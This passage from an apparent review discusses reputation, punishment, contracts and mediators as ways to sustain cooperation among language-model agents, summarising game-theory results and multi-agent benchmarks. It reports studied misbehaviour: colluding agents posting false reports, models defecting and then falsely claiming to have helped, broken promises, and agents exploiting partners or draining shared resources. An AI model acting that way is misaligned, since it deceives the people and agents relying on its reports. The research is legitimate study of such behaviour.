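Gossip increased cooperation in every model. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs, which suggests that some groups settled on cooperation and others on defection. This is unsurprising because both are equilibria. Each condition had five runs, and each agent made only four donor decisions per run, so the experiment shows that the models can start cooperating but not how long they would continue.

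Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as chat models and the other four as reasoning models. They conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when it isn't in their interest. The reasoning models never helped without gossip and rarely helped when the game had a known end. They cooperated more as δ rose. They mostly criticised defectors, whereas chat models tended to describe defections neutrally.

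This contrast may be weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than it seems. The reasoning group includes two "Instruct" models, a label that developers usually give to versions without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the cleanest comparison because it ran both with and without reasoning, and its results were nearly identical. The unprofitable cooperation without gossip came from only two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash-Lite.

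Zhu and colleagues also added dishonest agents. When one agent always defected and posted nothing, the others helped it less as reports accumulated. In another test, two colluders always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience. When donors could post reports about themselves, weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have helped, which hurt them later.

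Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 of unspecified meaning. Even after learning that 1 was positive, several models still did worse than with full messages. An agent that receives only a 0 can't tell whether the donor refused an honest agent or punished a defector, whereas a sentence can explain which.

An earlier experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had language models play a donation game over several generations. The higher-earning half of each generation survived, and new agents drew on the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, though results varied between runs. Zhu and colleagues point out that these agents got information about others' encounters from a central source, and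 that the game was finite, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. The study is therefore better evidence of the models' dispositions at the time than of whether reputation can give agents an incentive to cooperate. In the *CoopEval* benchmark, reputation helped less than repeated play with the same partner.

### Learning to manage a reputation

A language model can read that refusing to help will harm its reputation, but a reinforcement learner has to discover this from rewards, which is difficult because the effect is indirect. The learner's action changes what the recipient reports, the report changes how later donors treat the learner, and those donors' choices also affect other agents' reputations. By the time a reward arrives, the learner can hardly tell which of its actions led to it.

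*The Reciprocity Gradient*, from May 2026, gives the learner a way to calculate these effects. The learner watches the other agents and fits a model of how each one acts and reports. It then replays past sequences of encounters with these models in place of the real agents. Since every step is a smooth function, it can calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect each report, each later decision and its total payoff. It adjusts its donations and reports in the direction that increases this payoff.

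In the main test, the learner played with a constant defector and an agent that gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, while standard learning methods settled on giving almost nothing to anyone. When each pair met only once per episode, which is closer to how strangers interact, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation level. It still adjusted its donations to the recipient's reputation, but it sent the same report whatever the donor had done.

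The other agents in these tests followed fixed rules, so the results show that one learner can adapt to an existing reputation system, not that a group of learners would build one. The learner cooperates only to the extent that the system rewards cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that followed one of the leading eight, it learned to exploit partners in good standing.

### New identities and false reports

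All these systems depend on a bad record staying with the agent that earned it. A person who cheats on a marketplace can rejoin under a new name, and software can do so almost instantly and for free. If newcomers to the running game start in good standing, an agent can defect, discard its name and defect again, earning 3 points every round.

Newcomers therefore have to start at a disadvantage. Suppose that a newcomer must cooperate in its first round while its established partner defects. Cheating and rejoining then gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so an agent has no incentive to do it if δ ≥ 1/2. Wolitzky calls such schemes "dues paying" and cites a result by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that, when agents sometimes make mistakes, easily replaced pseudonyms limit the payoffs that any scheme can achieve. One round of dues also takes points from honest newcomers, 2% of the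 total for an agent that stays for 50 rounds and 20% for one that stays for five. Charging a fee for each new identity would also work, if the fee at least offsets the gain from cheating once. At δ = 0.8, a fee due when the agent rejoins in the next round must be at least 1.25 points.

Without any records, agents can still cooperate by staying with partners that treat them well and leaving those that don't. New partners have to begin with some rounds of mutual defection, so that starting again lowers an agent's payoff. In the running game, one such round is never quite enough, and two are enough if δ is at least 0.62. This works only for agents that can find a long-term partner.

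False reports are harder to prevent. In the gossip equilibrium, a recipient's report has no effect on its own payoff, so it has no reason to prefer the truth to a lie, and a small bribe or threat could change its report. Buyers on eBay faced such a threat when buyers and sellers rated each other. Wolitzky cites evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers often rated buyers just after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. A cheated buyer who expected retaliation had a reason to stay silent. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. One-sided ratings may be harder to arrange among software agents that both buy and sell, but a platform could hide both reports until the submission deadline has passed.

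*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* distinguishes deliberate deception from incomplete observation and honest mistakes. Averaging many reports reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't help if one operator wrote most of them. The operator can mislead others without forging any reports, because two of its agents can build perfect records by always cooperating with each other and reporting this truthfully. Those records would not show how the agents treat outsiders. Zhu and colleagues tested only two colluders, and their agents resisted partly by checking reports against their own experience. Agents that rarely meet twice have little such experience.

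The most direct remedy is to attach an agent's record to its owner or operator, who is harder to replace than a username. Even then, an operator can change the underlying model overnight, leaving a record of the old model's behaviour. Because cooperation differs so much between model versions, a platform might do well to treat a major upgrade as a partly new identity.

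## Can a group of agents punish its own free riders?

In a pair, an agent can punish an offender by refusing to help it. This is harder in a public goods game, because all the players share the pot and nobody can withhold one member's share. If the others stop contributing, they hurt each other along with the free rider.

In the three-player game with a multiplier of 1.5, three agents playing grim all drop from 1.5 points per round to 1 once one of them keeps its point. Mistakes make this threat more harmful in larger groups because they trigger it sooner. If each agent fails to contribute by mistake in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 34 rounds on average in a group of three and fewer than two in a group of 100. The one-round penance isn't much better in the group of 100. To punish one offender, the other 99 agents would have to withhold their contributions while it contributed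 alone, and each of them would get 1.015 points in that round instead of 1.5.

### How large must a fine be?

A fine lowers only the offender's payoff. Suppose that a defector in the running game pays a fine f with probability q. Without the fine, defecting would gain it 1 point, so the fine deters when

q × f > 1.

A fine imposed on every defection needs to be just over 1 point, and one imposed on a quarter of defections needs to be over 4. Cooperating then earns more points whatever the partner does, so δ no longer matters and even strangers who meet once will cooperate.

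If the system also fines cooperators by mistake, with probability p, the condition becomes (q − p) × f > 1. A large enough fine can therefore deter defection whenever q is greater than p. But cooperators lose an average of pf per round, and if p is half of q, that loss is at least 1 point, which wipes out their gain from cooperating. Shared punishments stop working at the same error rate, but fines have the advantage that the group can return the money to its members.

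An agent also can't pay more than it has. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a leader observes contributions and fines members, but can't deduct more than a member's balance. If an agent in the running game has 2 points when the fine is due, the fine deters defection only if the system catches more than half of all defections. An operator could exploit this by moving its agents' earnings elsewhere after each round, so a platform might need to ask for a deposit.

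### Who pays for the punishment?

Somebody has to impose the fine, and this usually costs something. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), a punisher contributes to the pot and also pays to fine each defector more than the punisher spends on the fine. Many experiments let players pay 1 to take 3 away from another player. Suppose, at that rate, that one player in the three-player game keeps its point, another contributes and spends a third of a point to punish the first, and the last contributes but does not punish.

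| | Before the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Free rider** | 2 | 1 |
| **Contributor who punishes** | 1 | 0.67 |
| **Contributor who does not punish** | 1 | 1 |

The free rider would have earned 1.5 by contributing, so a fine of this size would deter it. But the contributor who does not punish earns more than the one who does. The non-punisher is a second-order free rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves punishing defectors to others. If the game ends there, the punisher gives up a third of a point and gets nothing in return, so a self-interested agent would not punish, and a free rider that foresaw this would not be deterred.

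Future rounds can make punishing worthwhile in a small group. Suppose one fine makes the offender contribute from then on. At δ = 0.8, the punisher expects four more rounds and gains half a point in each from the extra contributions, so it spends a third of a point and gets back 2. Each contributor would still prefer that the other one punish the offender. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, the extra contributions bring the punisher only 0.06 points in total, so no member has a reason to punish alone.

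One answer is to punish those who fail to punish, though this brings back the earlier difficulty with chains of threats. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes a further problem. When nobody free rides, nobody has to punish, so the group can't tell which members would. Agents that wouldn't punish can then become common by chance, and free riders can follow. But in the model in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, punishing both kinds of free rider can solve both problems together, and there is an optimal balance between the two kinds of punishment.

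### Paying a common enforcer

Members can also pay in advance for someone to do the punishing, which is called pool punishment. The group can see who has paid, so it can identify second-order free riders even when everyone contributes to the public good.

Suppose each member of the three-player group pays a fee of 0.1 points, and the enforcer fines members 0.6 for keeping their point and 0.2 for not paying the fee. If the others contribute and pay, a member that does the same gets 1.4. It gets 1.3 if it pays the fee but keeps its point, or if it contributes but skips the fee. Without the fine for skipping the fee, it would get 1.5 by contributing and letting the others pay.

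That second fine seems to be essential in most models. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) reports a result by Karl Sigmund and colleagues that, when anyone can meet anyone, pool punishers always lose unless the pool also fines those who don't pay. They lose because they pay the fee even when there is nobody to punish. Results differ for populations in which agents interact only with their neighbours. Pool punishment could survive without the second fine in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011), but not in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012). This may be because the pool in the later model can run empty if there are too few punishers.

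People seem to accept this arrangement. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most subjects chose pool punishment over punishing each other when the rules also penalised second-order free riders. Getting pool punishment started is harder. According to *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015), it rarely emerges in very large populations, even when taking part is optional. In the paper's model, a matching fund that rewards cooperation can lead a population of free riders to adopt pool punishment, and the rewards eventually disappear.

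Language models asked to design rules also favour a central enforcer. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in three environments. In 30 runs they never proposed that an agent should pay to punish another, though they often proposed penalties for the simulation or an overseer to apply. The theory suggests that this is a sensible preference, but it assumes that an honest enforcer is available. (Outside enforcement through contracts or mediators raises the same issue.)

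### Punishment aimed at cooperators

Agents that can punish may choose the wrong targets. If they fine contributors as often as free riders, q equals p in the condition above, and no fine is large enough to deter free riding. If they fine contributors more often than free riders, the fines give agents another reason to free ride.

Letting agents punish each other may lower contributions among some language models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game, with and without the option of paying 1 point to remove 3 from another agent. This option raised contributions in a well-known experiment with people by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine open-weight models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by up to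 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never punished. The comparison doesn't show whom the models punished. Most of these models were small, and many contributed nearly everything without punishment, so it could hardly have raised their contributions.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* provides more direct evidence on which agents get punished. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, and free riders retaliated against cooperators who had punished them. The model with 32 billion parameters instead punished low contributors. A program had to extract each punishment from free text, so it may have misread some of them.

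### Letting agents choose a group with sanctions

Agents that dislike free riders could also move to a group that punishes them. In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues published in 2006, people chose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided sanctions at first, but by the end 93% were in the group that had them, where free riding had nearly vanished.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) adapted this game for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent picked a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to another 20 tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token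 spent on punishment took away 3. Agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't track one another between rounds. The prompt didn't tell the models what to aim for.

In the table, a choice counts as free riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. o3-mini ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

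| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
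| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |

Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns. The four conventional models became more cooperative over time. o1-mini became less cooperative; it left the group that had sanctions and ended with contributions near zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection, but each had only one run, while the others had five. "Free rider" therefore describes the two o1 models much better than it describes o3-mini.

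Punishment probably did not produce the cooperation. If all seven agents are in one group, a free rider gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. Just one punishment token from each of the other six would take away 18, enough to make free riding unprofitable. But every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment did the opposite. GPT-4o almost never punished. When Piedrahita and colleagues cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, Llama still contributed 94% of its tokens, though they ran this test only once.

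Punishment could also destroy more tokens than cooperation created. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Given what it contributed, o3-mini at high effort would have averaged about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. It got 37.0, less than the 40 that agents get if nobody contributes or punishes. GPT-4o earned the most, even though three other models contributed more.

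### Do reasoning models free ride, or follow incentives?

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in one-off games. OpenAI's o1 contributed in 20% of public goods games and GPT-4o in 96%. Reasoning versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude also cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts, though for Claude the difference was small. When given the chance to pay to punish someone who had treated a third player badly, o1 did so 59% of the time and GPT-4o 98%. For DeepSeek and Claude, the effect of reasoning on punishment varied from game to game.

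In a one-off game, contributing and punishing both lower an agent's own payoff, so these results could also mean that reasoning models simply follow incentives more closely. The gossip experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* supports this explanation, since reasoning models there helped when reputation made helping worthwhile. o1-mini's play also fits, because in the group without sanctions it correctly reasoned that it would not be penalised for contributing nothing. o3-mini's fixed contribution of about 10 tokens doesn't fit.

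A group of such models can still earn little by following incentives. Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round public goods game without punishment, telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four o1 agents earned 740 points on average, and groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total.

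An automatic fine larger than the gain from free riding would help distinguish the two readings, because a model that follows incentives should then contribute, while one that free rides out of habit should keep free riding. Piedrahita and colleagues varied the cost and strength of punishment but let the agents decide whether to use it.

### Draining a shared resource

Agents can also free ride by taking too much from something they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If one agent takes 10 tons more than its share, the lake has 20 tons fewer the next month. If all five then cut their catch equally to let the lake recover, each loses 4 tons. The greedy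 agent still gains 6 tons overall, while the other four lose 16 between them.

The agents could see each other's catches and discuss them afterwards, but they had no formal way to punish anyone. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios. Most models never did. Without communication, the more successful models overused the resource by 22% more. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, survival fell from eight of 15 runs (53%) to five (33%), although the others sometimes persuaded the newcomer to take less.

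These models are now old, but newer ones can fail in a similar way. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 a shared energy reserve and told each copy to keep its own electricity service running. The agents couldn't communicate, see what the others drew or punish anyone. When the reserve could refill as fast as the agents needed energy, they preserved it. In the scarcest condition, the group needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round and the reserve could replace at most 9.2. Each agent could have covered its share of the gap by switching off about 0.5 of its 3 kilowatt-hours of optional demand. Instead, the agents effectively emptied the reserve within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. They protected their service early on and then had to buy expensive backup power, almost all of it in the second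 half of the run.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would sustain the reserve without any enforcement, while those with a discount factor of 0.90 would drain it, much as the models did. The models may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models. The study tested no remedy, so it doesn't show whether punishment would have helped. Agents that can't see each other's withdrawals wouldn't know which agent to fine, but an operator with access to the meters would.

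*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added enforcement to the GovSim lake. Agents wrote laws as short programs and voted on them, and the simulation carried them out automatically. Laws could cap catches, fine offenders, move resources between agents or exile a member. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%. The gain is promising, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

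Laws made almost no difference when the lake could not feed all five agents. Even careful fishing yielded only 28 units per round and the agents needed 35, so using penalties to stop overfishing could not close the gap. The agents often proposed exiling someone, but they passed only 1.6% of the laws whose preview named the agent to be exiled. In a controlled test, models approved an exile law 8% of the time when the preview named who would be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs.

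## Do binding contracts and mediators work better than threats?

Contracts and mediators rely on something outside the agents, like the automatically enforced laws in Rehm's simulation. A contract binds players to pay each other amounts that depend on what they do. A mediator is a third party that follows a published plan in acting for every player who chooses to delegate to it. Both can make cooperation worthwhile in a single encounter between strangers, where threats about future rounds have no force.

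### A contract in the running game

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays its partner 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now earns half a point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever B does. More generally, let the payment be t. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant whenever t is greater than 1. A fine has the same threshold, but this payment goes to the victim.

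Each agent also has to want to sign, since the contract takes effect only if both do. If B signs, A gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way, so signing is never worse. (Two agents that both refuse are still in equilibrium, because neither can bring the contract into force alone.)

### A mediator in the running game

Suppose two agents can each act for themselves or delegate to a mediator. The mediator cooperates for both if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows A's payoff in each case.

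| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, and it beats defecting by a point if B delegates too. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that delegates alone still gets 1, the same as if it had defected. At δ = 0.8, grim is worth playing only if the partner plays it with probability at least 1/4, whereas delegating is worth doing if there is any chance that the partner will delegate.

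The mediator must not cooperate when too few players delegate. If it cooperated for a lone delegator, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and defection would be dominant again. In the three-player public goods game, it must contribute only if all three players delegate. If it also contributed for two, the third could stay out and get 2 instead of 1.5. As a result, if even one agent fails to delegate, everyone's payoff falls back to 1.

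### What the enforcer must be able to do

A contract needs someone to establish who defected and to collect the payment. As with a fine, the payment must be larger if the enforcer misses some defections, and the defector must be able to afford it. Because the victim receives the payment, an agent can gain by falsely accusing its partner, so the enforcer can't rely on the victim's word alone. The payoffs must also be transferable. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that one agent is emotionally attached to, which may be worth much less to another.

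A mediator transfers no money and only has to know which agents have delegated their moves to it, not what the others do. But the agents that delegate must give up control of their moves and trust the mediator to follow its plan. If a corrupt mediator sometimes defects for A and cooperates for B after both have delegated, B gets 0 instead of 2 in those cases. If this happens more than half the time, B does better to defect on its own.

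### Why promises to pay can fail

Both agents had to sign the contract above. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that separate binding promises, in which each agent commits to reward the other for cooperating, can fail to produce cooperation even when promises cost nothing to make and everyone keeps them.

In their example, mutual cooperators get 2 points each, a lone defector gets 4, mutual defectors get 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If each agent promises the other 2 points for cooperating, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But if B has made that promise, A does better by promising B slightly more than 1 point for each agent that cooperates, whether A or B. A would then have to pay B for A's own cooperation, which cancels about half of the 2 points B promised, so A prefers to defect. B still gains slightly by cooperating when A defects. A ends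 up with almost 3 points and B with almost nothing. B has the same option, so the efficient promises of 2 points each are not an equilibrium.

The general test is how much an agent could earn if it were the only one making promises. In terms of the four standard payoffs, an agent that intends to defect can pay its partner just over P − S to cooperate, and keep almost T − (P − S). Mutual cooperation can't survive if this is more than R, which happens when

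T − R > P − S.

Promises fail if an agent gains more by defecting on a cooperator than by defecting on a defector. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, the gains are 2 and 1. In the running game, both are 1, so if A defects and bribes B to cooperate, A is left with just under 2, less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. The running game also meets their full condition, so unilateral promises can support cooperation there, but they would fail if T rose from 3 to 3.1. Jackson and Wilkie give another prisoner's dilemma in which promises succeed, so Tewolde and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this work as showing that such promises won't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

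Several changes to the rules can make promises of payment work better. Jackson and Wilkie found that promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game, provided there are three or more players or a third party holds deposits. Two agents could also sign an exclusive contract that rules out further promises. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) let players pledge only small, capped amounts over several rounds, and the pledging continues only while everyone consents. They proved that this can achieve any outcome with the highest total payoff, provided everyone prefers it to the starting equilibrium. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, taking turns to make promises allows more efficient equilibria than making them simultaneously.

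### Four mechanisms tested on the same models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediation with repetition and reputation, and first proved a theorem that covers all four. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of a single round, contracts and mediation can each produce that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, and so can repetition and reputation if δ is high enough. The proof adapts grim to each mechanism. The agents play their parts in the better outcome, and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates, refuses to sign or fails to delegate. As with the folk theorem, the original equilibrium also remains possible. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect one mechanism to do better than another.

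The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played the running game, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Every combination of models played three times, making over 50,000 decisions in total.

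Under repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the agents could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. One version of reputation showed the partner's past encounters, and a fuller version also showed the histories of the agents the partner had met. Under contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a design and all the agents voted. Each agent then decided whether to sign the winning contract or, under mediation, whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

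The table shows the share of the possible gain that each mechanism recovered, where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows the average after selection among the models.

| Mechanism | Running game | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
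| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators did better than threats on average, but not in every game. Repetition, which relies on threats, did best in the trust game and was only slightly behind in the running game. Its weak results came from the games with more players or more options. Most of the lead contracts had over mediation came from the public goods game, where one agent can undo the mediator's plan by staying out. GPT-4o and Qwen usually signed contracts but often failed to delegate to mediators. In the running game, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points with mediators and 1.61 with contracts.

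The models were good at designing contracts. In the running game, 81% of the contracts they proposed made cooperation at least weakly dominant, and in the public goods game 94% did. A group needs only one good proposal to win the vote, so it can succeed even if some members propose bad ones.

Contracts can also divide the gains very unevenly, because payments can be larger than needed to deter defection. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", a problem that usually disappeared after selection.

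### Why selection favoured cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate selection among models. Without a mechanism, selection removed the models that still cooperated sometimes, mainly GPT-4o, and the recovered share fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the share rose to at least 99%.

Contracts and mediators change which model scores highest, and selection favours that model. If most agents delegate to a well-designed mediator, an agent gets 2 points by delegating and 1 by defecting. Against the final population in the running game, GPT-4o averaged 1.14 points under mediation and Gemini without reasoning averaged 2. As the less reliable models disappear, the rest meet reliable partners more often, so the whole population earns more.

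The simulation selected among only six models with fixed behaviour, so it doesn't show that a newcomer built to exploit them would fail. The theory gives some reassurance about contracts, because once both agents in the running game have signed one with t above 1, the newcomer also does best to cooperate. Repeated play has no such guarantee, since the best strategy depends on the opponents.

### The puzzle about reputation

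Reputation recovered the least, although in theory a public record should deter defection as well as a permanent partner does. Reputation also worked less well when the game was expected to last longer. Average payoffs in the running game were as follows.

| | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| **Reputation, simple record** | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
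| **Reputation, fuller record** | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.41 |

The results for repetition are unsurprising, because all three values of δ are above the risk-dominance threshold of 2/3. With the simple record, payoffs fell steadily as δ rose, even though a longer future should have made a good record more valuable. With the fuller record, the trend is less clear. Tewolde and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive and don't explain it.

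The way the experimenters averaged payoffs may explain part of this result. To reduce random variation, they ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. The first three rounds carry about two-thirds of the weight at δ = 0.7 but only about 30% at δ = 0.9. If cooperation declines over the rounds, the average payoff will fall as δ rises, even if δ doesn't affect the models' choices.

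Some results suggest such a decline. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. As with image scoring, a justified defection makes the punisher's own record look worse. The fuller record would have let the models check whether a defection was justified, but they did slightly worse with it, perhaps because the nested histories were hard to use.

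The theorem also offers less support here than it seems to, because its proof for reputation assumes records that go back to the first round. For records that cover only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues proved only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, so the threats that sustain it may not be credible. The gossip experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested reputation under easier conditions, since helping required a smaller sacrifice and reports were in words.

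### Why do other studies find more cooperation?

Without a mechanism, all the recent models in *CoopEval* defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. Other experiments with different tasks have found frequent cooperation. The models in *CoopEval* had to maximise their own points in a single round, whereas Affonso's played ten rounds, often against programs that reciprocated, so cooperating could earn them more.

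The wording of the task probably matters too. GPT-4o contributed in about 20% of the one-off public goods games in *CoopEval* and in 96% of Li and Shirado's. The two studies used different payoffs as well as different prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instruction to maximise points.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the prompt told bidders to establish cooperation by bidding low, to match low bids and to punish a rival that exploited them. Over successive runs of ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids and settled on the outcome with the highest combined payoff. This shows that language models can carry out a cooperative strategy they are given. *CoopEval* tests whether they choose to cooperate when told only to look after themselves.

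### Contracts that agents negotiate

The contracts in *CoopEval* could only attach a payment to each action. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents negotiate terms in a board game. Each agent had to cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for every move, and on many boards it needed chips that only its partner had. Agents could make non-binding promises to pay for a partner's later moves. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

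The agents could also negotiate a binding contract before they moved. When a program enforced the contract, the average joint score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each move, could do worse than no contract. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with a program-enforced contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one.

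Contracts in ordinary language and programmed contracts covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to reach the goal, so the agents still had to make further deals. They made about half as many of these deals under ordinary-language contracts as under programmed ones. When they turned down a deal, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under ordinary-language contracts, compared with 74% under programmed ones. They seem to have relied on the looser agreement for more than it covered.

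On boards where only one agent could reach the goal alone, programmed contracts raised the dependent agent's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the independent agent's. A self-interested independent agent would have little reason to sign unless the contract paid it to. People also reject some agreements that theory predicts they will accept. In the laboratory experiments in *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, binding payments reduced conflict, but 30% of responders rejected them.

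### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

When everyone delegates to a mediator, a single agent acts for the whole group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement, in which one coordinator served all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

In one task, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that couldn't cover them all. The score was the value of the finished jobs relative to the best possible plan. In another task, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeded if it booked the patient in time and found a new appointment for whoever it displaced. The facts that made a case urgent either came in one call or were spread over several.

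| Task | Model | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic, scattered facts | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, scattered facts | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |
| Clinic, scattered facts | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |
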